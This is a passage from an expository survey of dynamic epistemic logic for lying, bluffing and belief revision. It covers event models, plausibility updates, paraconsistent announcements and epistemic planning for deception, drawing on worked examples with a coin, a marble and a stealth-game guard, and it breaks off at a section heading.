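The speaker keeps all her arrows, because she learns nothing from her own statement. The listener keeps only the arrows to worlds where the speaker believes φ. The same rule applies to truthful announcements, lies and bluffs, which differ only in their preconditions.

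```
   loop: A                           loop: A, B
   T (tails, actual)  ---- B --->   H (heads)
```

After A's lie, A still believes that the coin shows tails, while B believes that it shows heads and that A believes so too. A single sentence has made B mistaken about both the coin and A's belief.

Under the listener's rule, B always trusts that A believes what she says, but may doubt that she is right. Suppose B thinks that A may have misread the coin. We then add a third world, X, in which the coin shows tails but A believes it shows heads. When A says "heads", B drops the arrow to T and keeps the arrows to H and X. B now believes that A believes the coin shows heads, but is still unsure what it shows.

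So a liar must be thought well informed, as witnesses in court often are. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues remark that when a lawyer asks a witness whether the accused was at home with her on the evening of June 6th, everyone assumes that she knows the answer, even if nobody can check it. A false alibi then directly changes what listeners believe about where the accused was.

Bluffing depends even more on reputation. If B, who has not looked, says "heads" to a latecomer who thinks B may have looked, the latecomer will believe it, and B will still be unsure. If the latecomer knows that B has not looked, the latecomer considers no world possible in which B believes heads, so the bluff fails.

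The logic states the effect of a lie on the listener as an axiom. Write [!_a φ]ψ for "after a truthfully announces φ, ψ holds" and, with the exclamation mark upside down, [¡_a φ]ψ for "after a lies that φ, ψ holds". Then:

[¡_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b[!_a φ]ψ)

The condition B_a ¬φ means that a believes φ is false and so is in a position to lie. If so, b believes ψ after the lie exactly when b believed beforehand that ψ would hold after an honest announcement of φ, because b takes the lie to be honest. The liar's own beliefs follow a separate axiom, [¡_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_a[¡_a φ]ψ), in which the second bracket also contains a lie because she knows she is lying.

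Putting "heads" for both φ and ψ shows how to use the first axiom. Talking does not turn the coin over, so "after an honest announcement of heads, the coin shows heads" amounts to B_a h → h. The axiom becomes:

[¡_a h]B_b h ↔ (B_a ¬h → B_b(B_a h → h))

If A believes the coin shows tails, her lie that it shows heads will convince B exactly when B already believes that if A believes heads, the coin does show heads. This condition held with two worlds and failed when we added X. It contains no announcement, so we can check in the present state whether the lie will work. Van Ditmarsch proves that repeated rewriting of this kind removes the announcements from every formula of the logic.

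Some lies cannot make the listener believe exactly what was said. Suppose A tells B, "The coin shows heads and you don't believe it." B drops the arrow to T and believes that the coin shows heads. But B cannot believe the whole sentence, because B is aware that its second half has just become false. Van Ditmarsch counts such a lie as successful if the listener believes the factual part. In a planning problem, no plan could achieve the goal of making B believe the whole sentence.

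### The same rule as an event model

The rule for agents can also take the form of an event model, applied with the ordinary product update. The model has three events, none of which changes any facts.

| Event | Precondition | Speaker's arrow leads to | Listener's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| truthful | B_a φ | truthful | truthful |
| lie | B_a ¬φ | lie | truthful |
| bluff | ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) | bluff | truthful |

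In the coin example, the lie can happen only at T and the truthful announcement only at H. The bluff can't happen in either world, because A has looked at the coin in both. The new state has two worlds, (T, lie) and (H, truthful). A has a loop at each world. B has an arrow from the first world to the second and a loop at the second, as before.

The loops in the speaker's column are enough only for introspective speakers, who are right about their own beliefs. If such a speaker A believes φ, all her arrows lead to worlds where she also believes φ, so she never needs an arrow from one event to another. A speaker who was wrong about her own beliefs would lose arrows in this update, although under the rule she should keep them all. Giving her arrows between all three events prevents this and makes no difference for an introspective speaker.

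### The riddle of the consecutive numbers

Lying is easy in the coin example because B has no information to check the lie against. It is harder in a puzzle that dates back to 1953. Someone whispers a natural number to Anne and another to Bill. The numbers differ by one, zero is allowed, and both players know all this. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3.

Write (2,3) for this state, with Anne's number first. Anne thinks that Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill thinks that Anne has 2 or 4. The relevant states form a chain, in which each line joins two states that the named player cannot tell apart:

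```
(0,1) --Bill-- (2,1) --Anne-- (2,3) --Bill-- (4,3) --Anne-- (4,5) ...
```

An honest conversation eventually reveals both numbers:

1. Anne says, "I do not know your number." Only with 0 would she have known it, so this rules out (0,1).
2. Bill says, "I do not know your number." With 1 he would now know that Anne has 2, so this rules out (2,1).
3. Anne says, "I know your number." Bill must have 3. With 4 she would still be hesitating between 3 and 5, so this rules out (4,3).
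4. Bill says, "I know your number," because only (2,3) is left.

Suppose instead that Anne opens with a lie, "I know your number." She would know it only in state (0,1), which Bill has already excluded because he has 3, so all his arrows disappear. In the story he says, "That's a lie", and van Ditmarsch ends the analysis there because that remark is not a move in the game.

Anne had reason to try the lie, because as far as she knew, Bill might have had 1. He would then have considered it possible that she had 0, believed her, and wrongly concluded that she had 0. The stricter preconditions would have excluded cases like this, where whether the lie works depends on a number the liar doesn't know.

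In the other scenario, Anne truthfully says "I do not know your number", and Bill lies by saying "I know your number." After Anne's remark, the state in which Bill would know her number is (2,1). Anne considers that state possible, so she keeps her arrow to it and drops the one to (2,3). She now believes that Bill has 1, when he actually has 3.

Anne announces, "I know your number." This is false, but she is not lying, because she believes it. Bill can work out her number from this announcement. He was unsure whether she had 2 or 4. If she had 4, she would have expected him to have 3 or 5. He could not have known her number in either case, so she would have recognized his lie. She must therefore have 2. Bill now knows her number, so the claim he made as a lie has become true.

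The plain update rule does not quite support that last inference. If Anne had 4, she would have lost all her arrows when Bill lied. She would then believe everything, including that she knew Bill's number, so her announcement would not rule out her having 4. Bill's inference works only if Anne's beliefs stay consistent when she catches a lie.

### Lies, mistakes and claims about one's own beliefs

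Anne's false announcement shows that a lie and an honest mistake can look similar to an observer. A speaker a who lies that φ believes φ is false (B_a ¬φ), whether or not it is, while an honestly mistaken speaker believes φ when it is false (¬φ ∧ B_a φ). The speaker can always tell from her own beliefs whether she is lying.

The listener b is in a worse position to tell whether a is lying. b will judge the announcement of φ to be a mistake if b believes that φ is false but that a believes it, and a lie if b believes that a thinks φ is false. Either judgment may be wrong, because b can be wrong about φ and about a's beliefs, and b cannot check this using only b's own beliefs.

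The riddle is an exception, because both players know the rules and start with correct beliefs about what the other can know. When Anne opens with "I know your number", Bill knows she does not and that she is aware of this, so she must be lying. In the second scenario, he knows that she is honestly mistaken, because he caused her mistake.

Neither player can bluff in the riddle, because every remark in it is about whether the speaker knows something, and agents with introspection are never unsure about that. Introspection also causes a problem for the definitions. Suppose A has no idea which side of the coin is up. If she says "heads", she is bluffing. If she says "I believe it's heads", she is lying, because she believes that she has no such belief (¬B_a h implies B_a ¬B_a h). But both remarks have the same effect on B, who keeps only the arrows to worlds where A believes heads.

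Van Ditmarsch would rather call both of them bluffs. His solution, roughly, is to remove the speaker's own "I believe that" from the front of an announcement before classifying it. He proves that every announcement has an equivalent in the required form, so this is always possible. As a result, "I believe it's heads" no longer counts as a lie about the speaker's state of mind, although most people would say it was one.

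Lies about other people's beliefs raise no such problem, and van Ditmarsch suspects that we judge them less harshly. In his example, a colleague is getting divorced. I know about it, and I know that you know, but we have never discussed it. To be tactful, I might begin by saying, "You may not know that X is getting divorced." I believe this is false, so it is a lie by the definition, but few people would blame me for it.

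### What the definition leaves out

Augustine's liar wants to deceive, but the precondition B_a ¬φ requires only that the speaker believe φ is false. Van Ditmarsch defends leaving out the intention by comparing his approach with theories of belief revision, which describe how someone absorbs new information and ignore why they accepted it. However, the precondition alone also counts reading a fairy tale aloud as lying. The title of his paper comes from a Grimms' tale in which a crab chases a hare and a cow climbs onto a roof, and anyone reading it aloud would be lying in almost every sentence.

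Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest giving each agent a second set of arrows to represent what that agent would prefer to be true, but they do not develop the idea. Other accounts of lying do include intentions.

Event models also do not represent the act of speaking or record who performs an action. They therefore cannot distinguish A's lie from any other event that A and B perceive in the same two ways, even one that nobody caused. Van Ditmarsch considers this a limitation, but he does not think that a lie needs words. He disagrees with some philosophers who hold that nobody can lie by keeping quiet, and gives the example of a puzzle in which children must step forward once they know that they have mud on their faces. A child who knows and does not step forward has lied, because everyone else will conclude that the child does not know.

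Expectations matter in games too. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues analyse a two-player version of Liar's Dice played with a coin. Each player stakes one euro. The first player tosses the coin, looks at it and keeps it hidden. If she says "tails", she loses her euro. If she says "heads", she adds another, and her opponent must either give up his stake or add a euro and challenge her. After a challenge, she wins if the coin shows heads and he wins if it shows tails.

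Her best strategy is to say "heads" whenever the coin is heads and to lie a third of the time when it is tails. His best strategy is to challenge two times out of three. She then wins a third of a euro per game on average. If she were not allowed to look at the coin, she could not lie, and with best play both would break even on average.

By van Ditmarsch and colleagues' own payoff table, a player who never lied would average a third of a euro against this opponent, the same as the player who lies. They give the figure as a sixth. Honesty lowers her average only when he realizes she never lies, because he can then give up his stake every time she says "heads", which reduces her average to zero.

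Poker players would call her false "heads" a bluff, but by van Ditmarsch's definitions it is a lie because she has seen the coin. It does not mislead her opponent, who, in the logical model of the game, considers both heads and tails possible before and after she speaks. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues first conclude that no real lying takes place, but later allow that she attempts to lie to an opponent too smart to believe her.

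They also admit that the logical model is too crude here. If she plays her best strategy, she says "heads" truthfully in half of all games and falsely in a sixth, so an opponent who hears "heads" should put the chance of heads at three in four. The model has only "possible" and "impossible", so it shows no change in the opponent's beliefs. It does show that the effect of a lie depends on what the listener expects. People in public life are supposed to tell the truth, and listeners who assume that they do will believe the lie. In Liar's Dice everyone knows that players say whatever helps them win, so the same false sentence doesn't give the opponent a false belief.

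## How the listener responds to a lie

In the coin example, A's lie worked because B had not looked under the cup. Suppose that B has looked too, and A still says "heads". Both agents consider only world T possible, where the coin shows tails and A believes it does. As the listener, B keeps only his arrows to worlds where A believes the coin shows heads. He has no such arrows, so he keeps none.

```
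   before:  T (tails, actual)    loop: A, B
   after:   T (tails, actual)    loop: A
```

B has no arrows left, so he considers no world possible and believes everything, like the mistaken agent in Son's example who looked at the coin. A planner given the goal ¬h ∧ B_b h would accept this outcome as a success, because the coin shows tails and B believes heads along with everything else. Adding ¬B_b ¬h to the goal excludes such plans, because it requires B to consider at least one heads world possible.

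Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three ways of responding to a statement that contradicts what one believes. A credulous listener accepts it and ends up believing everything. A sceptical listener ignores it. A revising listener accepts it and gives up the old beliefs that conflict with it. As an example of people who believe every lie, he describes the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which the hero tells people a fact, then its opposite, then the fact again, and they believe him each time. By his own definitions, these people are revising listeners, since credulous ones would have ended up believing everything at the first contradiction.

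### Listeners who reject what contradicts them

For one sceptical listener, b, and a speaker outside the model, van Ditmarsch uses three events.

| Event | Precondition | Listener's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| believable truth | φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ | believable truth |
| believable lie | ¬φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ | believable truth |
| rejected | B_b ¬φ | rejected |

If B has not looked at the coin, "heads" is a believable lie at T and a believable truth at H, and B comes to believe heads as before. If B has seen tails, only the event "rejected" can happen. Its only arrow is a loop, so B's beliefs don't change. A listener who rejects φ keeps the same beliefs whether φ is true or false, so one event covers both cases.

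With two listeners, b and c, the preconditions have to specify whether φ is true, whether b rejects it and whether c rejects it, which gives eight combinations. The two in which both listeners reject φ can share an event, which leaves seven events. By the same count, three listeners need fifteen events and n listeners need 2^(n+1) − 1.

The extra events are necessary because a listener who rejects a statement may still learn something from it. Suppose B has seen that the coin landed tails but thinks that C may not have looked. When the speaker announces "heads", B keeps his belief about the coin, but he now considers it possible that C believes heads. An event that left all of B's beliefs unchanged could not represent this change.

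The speaker may not know who has believed her, either. The logician Steiner, who proposed an early version of the sceptical rule, compared the listener to someone on the telephone who hears unwelcome news, shouts that the line is bad and hangs up. Van Ditmarsch objects that the caller cannot distinguish this call from one in which the listener would have accepted the news. When the speaker is an agent, his model therefore has six events, one for each combination of the speaker being honest, lying or bluffing and the listener rejecting φ or not. The speaker knows whether she is being honest, lying or bluffing, but she cannot tell from the event itself whether the listener has rejected φ. A listener who rejects φ cannot tell whether she was mistaken, lying or bluffing.

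This model still fails for some sceptical listeners. It tests only whether the listener believes that φ is false, but a listener can also disbelieve a statement because of who makes it. For example, the latecomer has no view on the coin but knows that B has not looked. Because he considers heads possible, the model treats B's statement "heads" as believable and sends his arrows to the event in which B honestly believes heads. That event cannot occur in any world he considers possible, so he still loses all his arrows.

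### Listeners who change their minds

To revise a belief, an agent needs some record of what to believe instead. In a plausibility model, this record is the agent's ranking of the worlds it cannot rule out. The agent believes what holds in all the most plausible worlds and knows what holds in every world in the ranking. The actual world can rank below the most plausible ones, so an agent can have a false belief without having ruled out the truth.

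Events have a ranking as well. Van Ditmarsch's listener finds it most plausible that a speaker is honest, less plausible that she is bluffing and least plausible that she is lying. Writing s <_b t for "b finds s more plausible than t", the update ranks the new worlds as follows:

(s, e) <_b (t, f) if and only if e <_b f, or b finds e and f equally plausible and s <_b t

The new information comes first, and the old ranking only breaks ties.

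Suppose Sally left the marble in the basket. She thinks it is probably still there, but that if Anne has moved it, it is more likely to be in the box than in the drawer. Anne knows the marble is in the basket but tells Sally, "It's not in the basket."

| World | Sally's ranking before | Anne's remark there | Sally's ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|
| basket (actual) | 1 | lie | 3 |
| box | 2 | honest | 1 |
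| drawer | 3 | honest | 2 |

Sally now believes that the marble is in the box, although Anne never mentioned the box. If Anne adds, "It's not in the box either," the box drops to the bottom of Sally's ranking and she believes the marble is in the drawer. To predict either result, a planner needs Sally's whole ranking of the locations, not just her initial belief that the marble was in the basket.

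The plausibility ranking also helps the latecomer interpret B's claim of "heads". He cannot regard it as honest, so he turns to the next most plausible explanation and concludes that B is bluffing. If Sally can see the marble in the basket, she has no other possible world to rank as most plausible, so she recognises the lie. In the film, however, the hero persuades his friends that he has only one arm while gesturing with both.

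A revising listener like Sally treats Anne's next remark as honest if she possibly can, however often Anne has lied to her. Van Ditmarsch acknowledges that his agents do not adapt to lies they have detected, and that they believe a statement either completely or not at all. *Multi-agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* (Fabiano et al., 2021) extends an epistemic planning framework with trust relations between agents and a way to handle beliefs that conflict with new information, so the effect of an announcement can depend on whether the listener trusts the speaker.

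### What counts as a reasonable revision

The usual standard for how a single agent should revise its beliefs is a list of postulates that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. Among other things, the agent should accept the new information and keep its beliefs consistent. If the new information is consistent with its existing beliefs, the agent should just add it and draw the consequences. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) extends the postulates to several agents in one Kripke model without a plausibility ranking, which is the usual kind of state in epistemic planning.

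Thielscher and Son rewrite the consistency requirement to apply to each agent's beliefs, because the statements true at an actual world never contradict one another, even if some agent there believes everything. An agent who accepts a consistent statement must end up with consistent beliefs, and no other agent's beliefs may become inconsistent if they were consistent before.

These postulates still allow odd behaviour. In "full-meet" revision, an agent adds information that is consistent with its beliefs. If the information contradicts them, the update discards the whole model and adds the information to a new one in which everybody believes only logical truths. Suppose B and C both believe the coin shows tails, and A convinces B that it shows heads. C then also loses her belief about the coin and comes to believe that B has no view on it. Thielscher and Son prove that full-meet revision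 satisfies all their postulates for a single revision, but call it too strong for practical use.

They also build revision out of event models. If B considers some world possible in which the new statement is true, one of their operators has him drop the worlds in which it is false. If he believes the opposite, the operator edits each world he considers possible, making the statement true there and changing as little else as it can. For example, if B believes the coin shows tails and hears "heads", the operator turns his tails world into a heads world. Everyone else thinks that nothing has happened, so C still believes that the coin shows tails and that B thinks so too. The postulates don't apply to her mistake about B because they cover only beliefs about facts.

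A simpler operator edits the worlds in every case. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies all their postulates, including those for repeated revision, but this does not follow from their printed definition. Suppose B has not seen the coin but is sure that a lamp is lit exactly when the coin shows heads. If B is told "heads", which is consistent with his beliefs, he should add it and conclude that the lamp is lit. The operator instead takes the world he considers possible where the coin shows tails and the lamp is unlit, and changes only the coin to heads. B is left unsure whether the lamp is lit, and no longer believes that it is lit exactly when the coin shows heads.

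### Lies about what the listener believes

An announcement about the listener's own beliefs, such as "The coin shows heads and you don't believe it", can change those beliefs, and therefore whether the announcement is true. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies such effects systematically, comparing whether a sentence is true before and after an outsider announces it to credulous listeners.

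| Before | After | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | successful | "The coin shows heads" |
| true | false | self-refuting | "The coin shows heads and you don't believe it" |
| false | true | true lie | "The coin shows heads or you believe it does" |
| false | false | impossible lie | "The coin shows heads" |

A sentence gets one of these names if the pattern holds in every model of the relevant kind, here those that satisfy the conditions for belief. Plain statements of fact appear twice because talking does not change facts such as which side of a coin faces up.

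Suppose a coin shows tails and B has not looked at it. Telling him "The coin shows heads or you believe it does" is an example of a true lie. The sentence is false when spoken, since the coin shows tails and B does not believe it shows heads. It is true at H, the world where the coin shows heads, so B keeps his arrow to H and drops his loop at T. He now believes that the coin shows heads, so the second half of the sentence is true and the whole sentence is too, although he is still wrong about the coin.

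A planner can easily miss this lie if its goal is for B to believe the announced sentence while the sentence is false. No plan can achieve that goal, because believing the sentence always makes it true. If B did not believe heads, he would be aware of this, so he could believe the sentence only by believing its first half, that the coin shows heads. The goal has to be ¬h ∧ B_b h, meaning that B wrongly believes the coin shows heads, and the planner has to choose the wording of the lie. The self-refuting sentence needs the same goal, because it can deceive B about the coin even though he can never believe all of it.

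"You believe the coin shows heads" also becomes true whenever someone announces it falsely, but only because B's beliefs break down. B is aware that he has no such belief, so he loses all his arrows and then believes everything. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore single out true lies that the listener considers possible beforehand. They also prove that true lies depend on conditions on the arrows. In a class of models without such conditions, the only sentences that always come true when announced falsely are those that are never false.

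Repeating an announcement can also change whether it is true. Ågotnes and colleagues construct a model in which the same sentence alternates between true and false forever as it is repeatedly announced, though the agents' beliefs stay consistent. The model needs infinitely many worlds because these announcements can only remove arrows, so in a finite model repetition must eventually stop having any effect.

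Other lies come true because people act on them. Ågotnes and colleagues adapt a Chinese folktale in which Yingtai and Shanbo are secretly fond of each other. Each will go to a party only if the other is going, and neither plans to. Their friend Mei privately tells each of them that the other is coming, so both change their minds and go. The event models for the lies change only beliefs, and two further events then change the facts about who is going.

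Mei's lies gave Yingtai and Shanbo false beliefs about each other's plans, but both beliefs are true by the time of the party. A planner with the goal "Yingtai wrongly believes that Shanbo is coming" would have to stop before Shanbo changes his mind. Each still has one false second-order belief. Yingtai thinks Shanbo has no idea whether she will come, and Shanbo thinks Yingtai has no idea whether he will, so each expects the other to be surprised.

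### Living with a contradiction

A listener can avoid contradiction by ignoring new information or by giving up old beliefs. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every other statement, so an agent can store conflicting information and keep reasoning. In *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026) add event models to such a logic. Their inspiration was Coup, a card game in which players lie about their cards and challenge one another to show them.

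In their logic, a statement can be true, false or both, and it can be announced even if it is both. Suppose Cath tells another player that she holds clubs, and then that she does not. The other player starts with three possible worlds: "clubs", "not clubs" and "both". The first announcement removes "not clubs" and the second removes "clubs". Only "both" remains, so the player knows that the information about clubs is contradictory, but draws no unfounded conclusions about anything else. In the ordinary logic, no world would remain after both announcements.

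The drawback is that the remaining world does not describe any possible hand of cards. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch say that agents here gather information instead of truth, and that the value of "clubs" need not match the card Cath originally held. This suits a database with conflicting entries but is less useful for modelling deception, because a belief is false only if it contradicts a fact.

They resolve the contradiction by changing the value. In a longer example, Cath tells two players that she does not hold clubs, then whispers to one of them that her statement was unreliable. He challenges her, and she shows a spade. The event for showing the card sets "clubs" to plainly false in every remaining world. Both players then know that she has no clubs, and each knows that the other knows it.

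Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch also sketch a version that removes arrows and keeps the real card in the model. After Cath's two statements, the other player's arrows all lead to the "both" world. If Cath then shows her card and the player takes this as hard evidence, those arrows disappear too, leaving none, and the player believes everything. To prevent this, Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch bring back a plausibility ranking. They still consider paraconsistent logic more economical, but when a listener is wrong about a real card, it only postpones the revision.

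### Safe lies and later corrections

Van Ditmarsch proposes a condition under which a's lie to b that φ should succeed:

B_a ¬φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ ∧ C_ab((B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) ∧ ¬(B_b φ ∨ B_b ¬φ))

C_ab stands for common belief, which means that both agents believe the statement, both believe that both believe it, and so on. In the coin example, A believes the coin shows tails, B considers heads possible, and they commonly believe that A has a belief about which side is showing and B does not. For listeners with consistent beliefs and introspection, the middle part, ¬B_b ¬φ, follows from the common belief.

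The condition describes the whole situation, but the liar, A, can plan using only her own beliefs. Her plan must work in every world she considers possible, so she must at least believe that B thinks she might be sincere, B_a ¬B_b ¬B_a φ. A safe lie requires this belief, although the definition of lying does not. She must also expect B to think she is well informed.

If the speaker misjudges listener B, the result depends on what kind of listener he is. A credulous B ends up with inconsistent beliefs, which no longer predict anything he will do. A sceptical B keeps his view of the facts, but the attempt may reveal information to him. In the riddle of the consecutive numbers, Anne's failed lie gives a sceptical Bill reason to think that her number is 2, because if it were 4 she would have known that he could not believe her. A revising B may accept even a lie that contradicts his beliefs,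 unless he is certain that it is false.

For a lie to keep working, B must still believe it after hearing other claims. The sceptic is the easiest to keep deceived. Once he has accepted "heads", the truth contradicts what he believes, so he rejects it and keeps the first claim he heard. A revising listener instead believes the most recent claim. Neither rule is sensible for someone who lifts the cup and looks, so a planner needs to treat seeing and being told as different actions.

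Plausibility models can do this by treating what an agent sees as hard evidence, which removes worlds from the ranking. After Anne's first lie, Sally ranks the box first, the drawer second and the basket last. Finding the box empty removes the box world, so she now believes the marble is in the drawer. Evidence against one false belief can thus lead to another, as long as the listener doesn't question the lie behind both. Sally returns to the basket only after she has looked in the drawer too.

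Retracting a lie may not undo all its effects either. B thinks the lamp is lit exactly when the coin shows heads. A says "heads", so B concludes that the lamp is lit. A then retracts this and says "tails". Thielscher and Son's operator that edits worlds only when the news contradicts B's beliefs changes the one world B still considers possible from heads and a lit lamp to tails and a lit lamp. If A had said "tails" at the start, B would have concluded that the lamp was off. One of the postulates for repeated revision requires B to end up with the same beliefs about facts in both cases, and Thielscher and Son acknowledge that this operator does not satisfy it in general.

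In a plausibility model, A's lie only moves the tails worlds down B's ranking. When she retracts it, they move back up in their old order, with the unlit-lamp world first, and B is right about both the coin and the lamp. If B edits worlds instead of reranking them, A can lie about the coin, correct herself, and leave him with a false belief about the lamp, even though she never mentioned it. A deceiver therefore needs to know how B revises his beliefs as well as what he believes.

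## Searching for a plan that deceives

A deceiver who can predict the effect of each lie or hidden move still has to put them in the right order. Formally, this is an epistemic planning problem, which consists of an initial epistemic state s0, a finite set of actions with their event models, and a goal formula φ_g.

Write s ⊗ a for the state that the product update gives when action a happens in state s. A solution is a sequence of actions a1, …, an in which each action's precondition holds when its turn comes and

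s0 ⊗ a1 ⊗ … ⊗ an ⊨ φ_g

A deceiver's goal includes a false belief: ¬p ∧ B_b p ∧ ¬B_b ¬p. The last conjunct excludes plans that achieve B_b p only by making b believe everything. A planner can reach this goal by making b believe p while p stays false, as A does when she lies about the coin, or by making p false while b still believes it, as Anne does when she moves the marble. If the deceiver cares which of these happens, the goal has to include that too.

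### Whose actions count

Löwe and colleagues define three versions of the problem, which differ in who acts. In the absolute version, a solution is any sequence of actions that reaches the goal, provided each action's preconditions hold when it occurs. Event models do not specify who performs an action, so the other two versions add a function that lists the events each agent can bring about. In the single-agent version, every action in the plan must be on the planning agent's list, and nobody else acts. In the adversarial version, the agent's actions fill only some of the places in the sequence. The plan must reach the goal for every permitted way of filling the remaining places, and at least one such way must exist.

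Suppose Anne wants Sally to be wrong about where the marble is. The plan "Sally leaves, then Anne moves the marble" solves the absolute problem, even if Sally does not intend to leave. To solve the single-agent version, Anne needs an action of her own that gets Sally out of the room. Even that plan fails the adversarial version if Sally can come back early and catch her, or look in the box afterwards.

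Löwe and colleagues say that solving the adversarial version essentially means finding a winning strategy in the game-theoretic sense. Their definition is stricter, because it fixes the agent's actions in advance, place by place, so Anne cannot choose her actions in response to Sally's. They leave to future work the more common case in which other people have their own aims and may help or hinder the agent.

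### The guard who pretends not to notice

Löwe and colleagues take their example from *Thief: The Dark Project*, a 1998 video game in which the player sneaks past computer-controlled guards. The original guards acted only on whether they believed the thief was there. In their version, Löwe and colleagues also give a guard beliefs about the thief's beliefs.

The thief and the guard are both present, but neither is sure that the other is. Either can make a noise or see the other from behind, or they can meet face to face. Whoever makes a noise reveals their presence and realises that anyone nearby has heard. Someone seen from behind does not notice being seen. The guard has three ways to attack. Here p_t means "the thief is present" and p_g means "the guard is present".

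| Attack | Precondition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ambush | p_t ∧ ¬B_t p_g | The thief is there and does not believe the guard is |
| Trick | p_t ∧ B_t p_g ∧ ¬B_t B_g p_t | The thief is there and believes the guard is, but does not believe the guard has noticed him |
| Rush | p_t | The thief is there |

The guard tricks the thief by acting as if he had seen nothing and then attacking by surprise. Löwe and colleagues describe this as exploiting the thief's mistaken belief that he is unnoticed, which in symbols would be B_g p_t ∧ B_t ¬B_g p_t. The precondition they write down is weaker, because it also holds when the thief has no idea whether the guard has noticed him, or correctly believes that the guard has not.

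### Legal plans that an agent cannot knowingly carry out

The thief is correct about this in one of their examples. The plan "the thief sees the guard from behind, then the guard tricks him" is legal at the start of the scene, because after the first step the thief believes the guard is there and does not believe the guard has noticed him. But the guard doesn't know there is a thief, so he has no reason to try it.

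Now suppose the guard has already seen the thief from behind. He believes the plan is legal, since he could turn to the wall, let the thief see him, and then play the trick. But he still cannot carry it out knowingly. In this model nobody notices being seen from behind, so the guard will not believe that the thief has seen him, and therefore will not believe that the trick's precondition holds.

Write ⟨e⟩ψ for "e can happen, and ψ holds afterwards", b_t for the thief seeing the guard from behind, and ⊤ for a formula that is always true. The three conditions are then:

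| Condition | In symbols | At the start | After the guard has seen the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is legal | ⟨b_t⟩⟨trick⟩⊤ | yes | yes |
| The guard believes it is legal | B_g⟨b_t⟩⟨trick⟩⊤ | no | yes |
| The guard can knowingly carry it out | B_g⟨b_t⟩B_g⟨trick⟩⊤ | no | no |

The extra B_g in the last row matters because it requires the guard to believe now that, after the first step, he will believe he can take the second. Löwe and colleagues suggest using a new event to model a guard who deliberately shows his back. The event looks the same to the thief, but the guard notices it.

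The guard also has a plan that works without any new event. He can make a noise and then use the trick. He can follow this plan knowingly, because he knows that he made the noise and that the thief heard it. The thief now believes the guard is there and still thinks himself unnoticed, but this time he is wrong about being unnoticed, because the guard saw him earlier. Knowing execution partly makes up for the weak precondition, because a guard who knowingly uses the trick believes the thief is there, so a thief who thinks himself unnoticed must be mistaken.

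Löwe and colleagues wrote a simple planner that tries every plan up to a certain length that ends in an attack. In a sample run, it found no plan at first. Once the guard had seen the thief from behind, the planner chose "noise, then trick", with a warning to avoid a face-to-face meeting or a noise from the thief. Then the thief stepped on a twig and knew that any guard nearby would have heard him. The trick was no longer available, so the planner switched to an ambush.

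The game is small enough for this to work. Six distinct worlds are enough to model any sequence of its events. Once the thief believes that the guard has noticed him, no event in the game can change his mind, so a planner could drop every plan that ends in the trick. Löwe and colleagues call the game a toy example and do not claim that the method scales.

### Adding lies to a planning language

None of the guard's actions is a lie. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) noted that existing languages for describing epistemic planning problems did not support comprehensive reasoning about trust, dishonesty or deception. The action language mA\*, which builds event models from short statements about who observes what, originally covered only truthful announcements. Pham, Son and Pontelli (2022) extended it to lies and bluffs in *Update Models for Lying and Misleading Announcements*,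 calling a bluff a "misleading announcement".

In the extended language, a modeller writes only that agent A can announce "heads", without defining a separate action for lying. If A believes the coin shows heads when she makes the announcement, the update uses the event model for truthful announcements. If she believes it shows tails, the update uses the model for lies, and if she has no belief either way, it uses the model for bluffs. A planner can therefore find a plan that involves lying by trying an ordinary announcement in a state where the speaker believes the opposite.

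Pham and colleagues assume that listeners keep their existing beliefs if they already have a view on the announced statement, even a wrong one, or if they realise that the speaker is being untruthful. Everyone else believes what they hear. These listeners are close to van Ditmarsch's sceptics. Under these assumptions, a planner can lie successfully only to people who are undecided. To fool someone who is already sure, it has to change the facts without that person noticing.

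The model for a lie that φ has six events. The table gives each event a plain name and lists the agents whose arrows lead to it from the lie itself.

| Event | Precondition | Whose arrows lead there |
|---|---|---|
| lie (actual) | the speaker believes φ is false | the speaker, and listeners who believe that the speaker thinks φ is false |
| rejected | φ is false | agents who believe φ is false, and listeners who believe that the speaker thinks so |
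| accepted | φ is true | listeners who do not believe φ is false |
| overheard, φ false | φ is false | partial observers |
| overheard, φ true | φ is true | partial observers |
| nothing happened | none | oblivious agents |

Suppose A has seen tails and says "heads". Her own arrows lead to "lie" and "rejected", and she keeps her belief that the coin shows tails. An undecided listener who suspects nothing has arrows only to "accepted". That event can happen only in worlds where the coin shows heads, so he drops all the others and believes her. A listener who has also seen tails has arrows to "rejected" and keeps his belief. If a listener is undecided about the coin but thinks A believes it shows tails, his arrows lead to both "accepted" and "rejected", so he stays undecided.

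The two "overheard" events model a partial observer, who sees A talking about the coin but can't make out what she says. In one event the coin shows tails and the listeners come to believe tails, and in the other it shows heads and they come to believe heads. The partial observer considers both possible, so he learns nothing about the coin but concludes that the listeners now know which side is up. They have actually accepted a lie, so A has misled him as well.

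The model for bluffs has the same six events, but the speaker must have no view on φ, and listeners reject the announcement if they believe she has none. This solves the problem of the sceptical latecomer, who knew that B had not looked at the coin and so lost all his arrows when B said "heads". In this model he keeps his arrows to both heads and tails and remains undecided.

But with separate models for lies and bluffs, a listener's response can depend on what the speaker privately believes, which the listener cannot observe. Suppose B has secretly looked and seen tails, and the latecomer still thinks that B has not looked. If B says "heads", the update uses the model for lies, in which the latecomer rejects the announcement only if he believes that B thinks the coin shows tails. He doesn't, so his arrows lead only to "accepted" and he believes B. Yet he rejected the same word when B was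 bluffing, although his own position was the same. A planner using these models can therefore rely on lies that no sensible listener would believe.

### Five steps to a false belief about the coin

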